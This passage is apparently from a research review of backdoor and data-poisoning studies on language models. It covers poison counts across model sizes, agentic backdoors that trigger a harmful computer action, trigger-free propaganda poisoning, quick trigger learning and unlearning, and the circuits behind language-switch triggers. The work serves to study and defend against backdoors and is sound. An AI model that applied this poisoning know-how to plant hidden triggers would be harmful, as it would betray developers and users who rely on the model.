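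### Where a constant count fails

The 250 documents were enough for a simple behaviour that Souly and colleagues measured during pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder behaviour, a specific harmful action by a model that operates a computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch and measured the behaviour after clean post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant. A test prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the action.

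With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0% for every model size. With 50,000, it was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, so the middle model's higher rate may be noise. These results provide no evidence that a fixed number of poisoned documents works across model sizes.

Either the harder behaviour or the later training could be responsible. Hu and colleagues can't easily separate the two, because the tests use a conversation format that the models haven't learned before post-training. Souly and colleagues did find that later training can remove a backdoor quickly when the training targets the behaviour. They fine-tuned a poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo on German questions with English answers, and 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%.

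Hu and colleagues also provide evidence that model size matters. When all three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same poison, average success for one type of trigger rose with model size, from 13% to 52% to 93%. A larger model may make up for some of the dilution of the poison in its larger corpus.

The share or amount of poison clearly matters for effects other than backdoors. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted trigger-free text that favoured one answer over another. In a model with 65 million weights, preference for that answer rose by 3.0 percentage points when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the damage to a model's performance on clean text grows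 as a power of the poison rate. A gradual shift in preference or quality has no threshold like the point at which a backdoor starts working.

### Learning a trigger in fifty steps, and removing it

A model that already knows language can learn several triggers quickly. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of six open models for 50 steps with Adam. They used eight triggers, each made of three uncommon words. Two switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two changed the text to upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB".

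Each added trigger appeared in about 1% of the 1,024 sequences in every batch, so a model saw it roughly 500 times over 50 steps. Most of the backdoors worked afterwards, though some models learned some of them only weakly or not at all. Souly and colleagues found that close to this number of examples was sufficient in pretraining. But the model saw about ten examples at each step, so this result doesn't show how quickly it would learn a trigger that appears once in a thousand batches.

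The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time by training for 20 steps on text in which a normal continuation followed that backdoor's trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, and so did removing either of the case backdoors. Twenty steps of training on text without triggers had no such effect, so the suppression wasn't simply forgetting caused by further training.

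The small-step argument about gradient alignment implies that training to remove one backdoor also weakens another if the two gradients have a positive dot product. The transfer therefore suggests that the gradients for removing different backdoors can overlap. It doesn't show that the gradients overlapped while the model was learning the backdoors, or that the gradients of samples with the same trigger shared a direction.

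Removing other backdoors hardly affected the fixed-sentence backdoors, but removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Gradient overlap alone can't explain this asymmetry, because the dot product of two gradients is the same in either order. The fixed-sentence backdoors may have been stronger to begin with. All the poisoned samples for such a backdoor share an output as well as a trigger, so by the gradient argument their gradients should be the most closely aligned.

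Bouger and colleagues raise a more mundane possible explanation for the transfer, that the models learned to ignore odd three-word sequences. This can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed-sentence backdoors had triggers of the same form and survived. When the researchers replaced the positive-tone trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the emoji trigger still noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French trigger had little effect on the emoji one.

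They also measured how far each removal shifted the activations in every attention head and feed-forward block. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text, and feed-forward blocks process each position separately. The more closely a removal's pattern of shifts matched the pattern from removing a given backdoor directly, the weaker that backdoor became. In the Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between the mismatch in these patterns and the backdoor's remaining success was about 0.88 to 0.95.

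The measure records only the size of each component's shift, so the correlation is weaker evidence for a shared direction than it looks. Two removals could change the same heads by the same amounts in opposite directions and still match perfectly. Some of the correlation is also expected, because two models that have stopped responding to a trigger should process triggered text similarly.

### A new detector for an old ability

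A backdoor that switches the language needs parts that recognise the trigger and parts that produce the new language. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for both in the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. During pretraining, the developers had planted harmless triggers that switch English text to French or German.

To find the heads that respond to a trigger, Lasnier and colleagues gave the model a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much this raised the probability of the first word in the new language. To find the heads that normally encode the output language, they did the same with English and foreign contexts that contained no trigger.

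The lists of the ten most important heads from each test had between three and six heads in common. Their Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, compared with an expected value below 0.01 by chance. The most important shared head usually produced similar outputs for a trigger and for ordinary text in the same language.

Some overlap is expected because both tests look for heads that make the next word French or German, but the model didn't build a completely separate route from the trigger to the new language. This could make a backdoor easier to learn. If a feature for "write in German" already exists, many poisoned samples can push the model towards using it from the first training step, even though their German words differ. Their gradients in the upper layers could then align before the model has learned the trigger.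 Lasnier and colleagues studied finished models, so they couldn't observe whether this happened.

The shared heads aren't always essential. Switching them off made German text much harder for the models to predict, both after the trigger and in ordinary German contexts, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models several ways to produce it.

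Recognising the trigger is different, because a model doesn't learn from clean text to treat those three words as a signal for German. Lasnier and colleagues replaced the activations layer by layer and found that a representation of the trigger formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. In the largest model, it formed within the first four to seven layers. Most of the heads that then affected the output language were in much later layers.

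This division may help reconcile two studies that Bouger and colleagues cite, one that located backdoors in early feed-forward blocks and another that found their traces concentrated in deeper layers. The division also fits Khilar's weight traces, in which changes in the early layers reveal trigger words. A search for u_b in a language model should therefore treat early and late layers separately. Poisoned gradients can agree in the early layers because the samples share a trigger, but they may agree in the late layers because the samples share a behaviour that the model already knows.
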